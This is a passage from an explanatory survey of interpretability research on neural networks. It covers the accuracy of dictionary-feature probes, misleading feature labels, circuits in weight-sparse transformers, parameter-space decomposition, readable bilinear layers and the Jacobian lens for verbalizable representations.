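An earlier study by other researchers had slightly favoured dictionary features. Kantamneni and colleagues found that the choice of comparison could explain such a result. Their classifiers had used activations from only the last token (a word or piece of a word) in each text. When they let the dictionary classifiers use each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, the dictionary classifiers' share of wins rose to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% once the standard classifiers could also use the whole text.

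The experiments also showed that some features had misleading descriptions. One feature, described as being about living rooms, detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. On French translations its AUC was 0.64, and the French phrase didn't activate it at all. The feature represented some English words more than a kind of room. Another feature detected Italian subjects with an AUC of 0.989 but was automatically described as "names of researchers and scientific authors".

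Kantamneni and colleagues don't regard their study as a wholesale critique. They mention a contrary result by Gallifant and colleagues (2025), who used a modified version of the method to beat standard classifiers on safety-related datasets, though those classifiers used only a single token. They also acknowledge that even a perfect dictionary might help only a little. This is reasonable because a dictionary computes its features from the activations and so can't add information to them.

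A dictionary can also be useful without improving accuracy. In a well-known dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, one dictionary feature did not match many of the labels. The researchers checked those sentences and found that the labels were often wrong. A majority vote of three language models later differed from 25% of a sample of the labels. The researchers could also find this kind of error with logistic regression, but they first noticed it through the dictionary feature.

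### Networks with few connections

Developers can also train a network to be easier to interpret. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI with transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. They trained the networks on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest networks, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. With so few connections, a neuron can't easily take part in many unrelated calculations.

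The researchers wrote 20 small tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the network, called a circuit, that could still do the task well when everything outside it was frozen at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit made performance on the task much worse.

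The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections, and every step has a meaning that a programmer can check. One neuron in an early layer responds to both kinds of opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later part of the network uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

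Another circuit determines whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding tokens and compares the result with a threshold. In an invented example, two opening brackets among ten tokens give an average of 0.2 and one gives 0.1, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. Two brackets among 40 tokens give only 0.05, which is below the threshold. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the network would close a long nested list with one bracket instead of two, and it did. Ordinary networks of similar ability made the same mistake. A correct prediction about new inputs is much stronger evidence for an explanation than a plausible description of what a neuron detects.

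The sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones of similar ability, and keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights is still hard. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits that looked simple and studied them by hand, which took about a day each. In more complex tasks, some nodes still had several functions. The researchers think such networks are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

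Researchers have tried to use sparse networks to explain ordinary dense ones. They trained a sparse network alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate each network's activations into the other's. When they changed the sparse network's activation for the type of quotation mark and translated that change through a bridge, the dense network became much more likely to choose the other mark. They describe these results as preliminary.

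*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) comes closer to Lipton's requirement by examining single weights. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse networks can be explained individually, which is not true of dense networks. It also counts zero weights as trivially interpretable. This is fair, since a zero means there is no connection, but if 999 of every 1,000 weights are zero, then 99.9% of the network counts as interpretable before any nonzero weight has been explained. The fraction of nonzero weights that can be explained is therefore a more useful measure.

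### Splitting the weights instead of the activations

Even when every feature is known, some connections between them may mean nothing. In the triangle, feature 1 changes the reading for feature 2 by −0.5, although the two are unrelated. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call such connections interference weights and consider them a central problem in explaining how a network works in general, rather than why it gave one particular answer.

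Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, look for parts in the weights themselves. Their method writes the network's parameters θ as a sum of components:

θ ≈ P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

Each component contains a value for every weight in the network, though many of these values may be zero. Training adjusts the components to meet three requirements:

- Faithfulness: the components add up to the original parameters.
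- Minimality: for any one input, a few components are enough to reproduce the network's output.
- Simplicity: each component uses as little of the network's machinery as possible.

In the triangle, six weights map the three features to the two neurons. These weights split into three components, each containing the two weights for one feature. When only feature 1 is active, the network needs only the first component. Components can also span several layers. If a network stores the fact that the sky is blue in weights scattered over many layers, one component could contain all of them, and removing it should not change the output for inputs where the network doesn't use that fact.

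Braun and colleagues tested the method on three toy networks whose mechanisms they already knew: the superposition model of Elhage and colleagues, a network that computed more functions than it had neurons, and one that spread such functions over several layers. The method recovered the mechanisms in all three, up to a small error. This is a stricter test than researchers usually have for dictionary features, because they could compare the components with a known answer. But the networks were tiny, and the method requires a lot of computation and is sensitive to its settings.

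Finding which components an input needs by testing every combination would take far too long, so Braun and colleagues estimate each component's importance from gradients and keep a fixed number of the highest-ranked ones. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) pursue the same three properties without this selection step.

### A digit classifier with readable weights

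Some networks have a form that makes their weights readable without any such search. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, studied networks, including digit classifiers, whose layers multiply two weighted sums together instead of applying a nonlinear function to one. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) gives the formula for such a layer:

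g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

where ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. If a digit's score is a weighted sum of these outputs, it is also a weighted sum of products of pixels. There are far too many of these products to read, but a standard technique called eigendecomposition can rewrite the score as

score = λ₁(v₁ · x)² + λ₂(v₂ · x)² + …

Each v contains one number per pixel, so a person can view it as an image. Pearce and colleagues found that the weights had an interpretable low-rank structure, so a few of these terms account for most of the computation. They also report that bilinear layers perform competitively with ordinary ones.

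The four-pixel task described earlier shows what such a layer can do. If a dark pixel counts as 1 and a white one as −1, the product x₁x₂ is 1 when the two top pixels match and −1 when they differ. A single bilinear unit can therefore tell horizontal lines from diagonal ones, which no linear classifier can do. The product also equals

((x₁ + x₂)/2)² − ((x₁ − x₂)/2)²

The first term is large when the pixels match and counts in favour of a horizontal line, while the second is large when they differ and counts against it. A person can state what each term means.

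The squares make these pictures harder to read than the templates of a linear classifier, because an input image x that falls mainly on the negative parts of v can raise the score as much as one that falls on the positive parts. A viewer therefore has to treat each picture as a contrast between two areas rather than as a drawing of a digit. According to *Weight-based Decomposition*, weight decay and adding noise during training made the features look more interpretable, so the clarity of the pictures depends partly on training.

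### Features that a language model can put into words

Researchers have to name dictionary features after finding them, and the living-room example shows how a name can be wrong. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, start from the model's output instead. Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how activations affect what the model eventually writes, averaged over many contexts (summarised in MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, 2026). For example, if a pattern of activations tends to make the model write "Paris" later, the lens would associate that pattern with Paris.

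Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic call the resulting set of representations the J-space. They compare it to the global workspace, which a theory in neuroscience describes as the small part of the brain's activity that people can report and use for deliberate reasoning. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe the J-space as occupying a band of intermediate layers.

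The Jacobian lens labels an activation with the words it makes more likely, which avoids having to guess a feature's name from examples. But those words may not describe everything the activation does inside the network. In global workspace theory, most of the brain's processing takes place outside the workspace. If language models are similar, the lens can name some of their intermediate results, but not most of the calculations that produce them.
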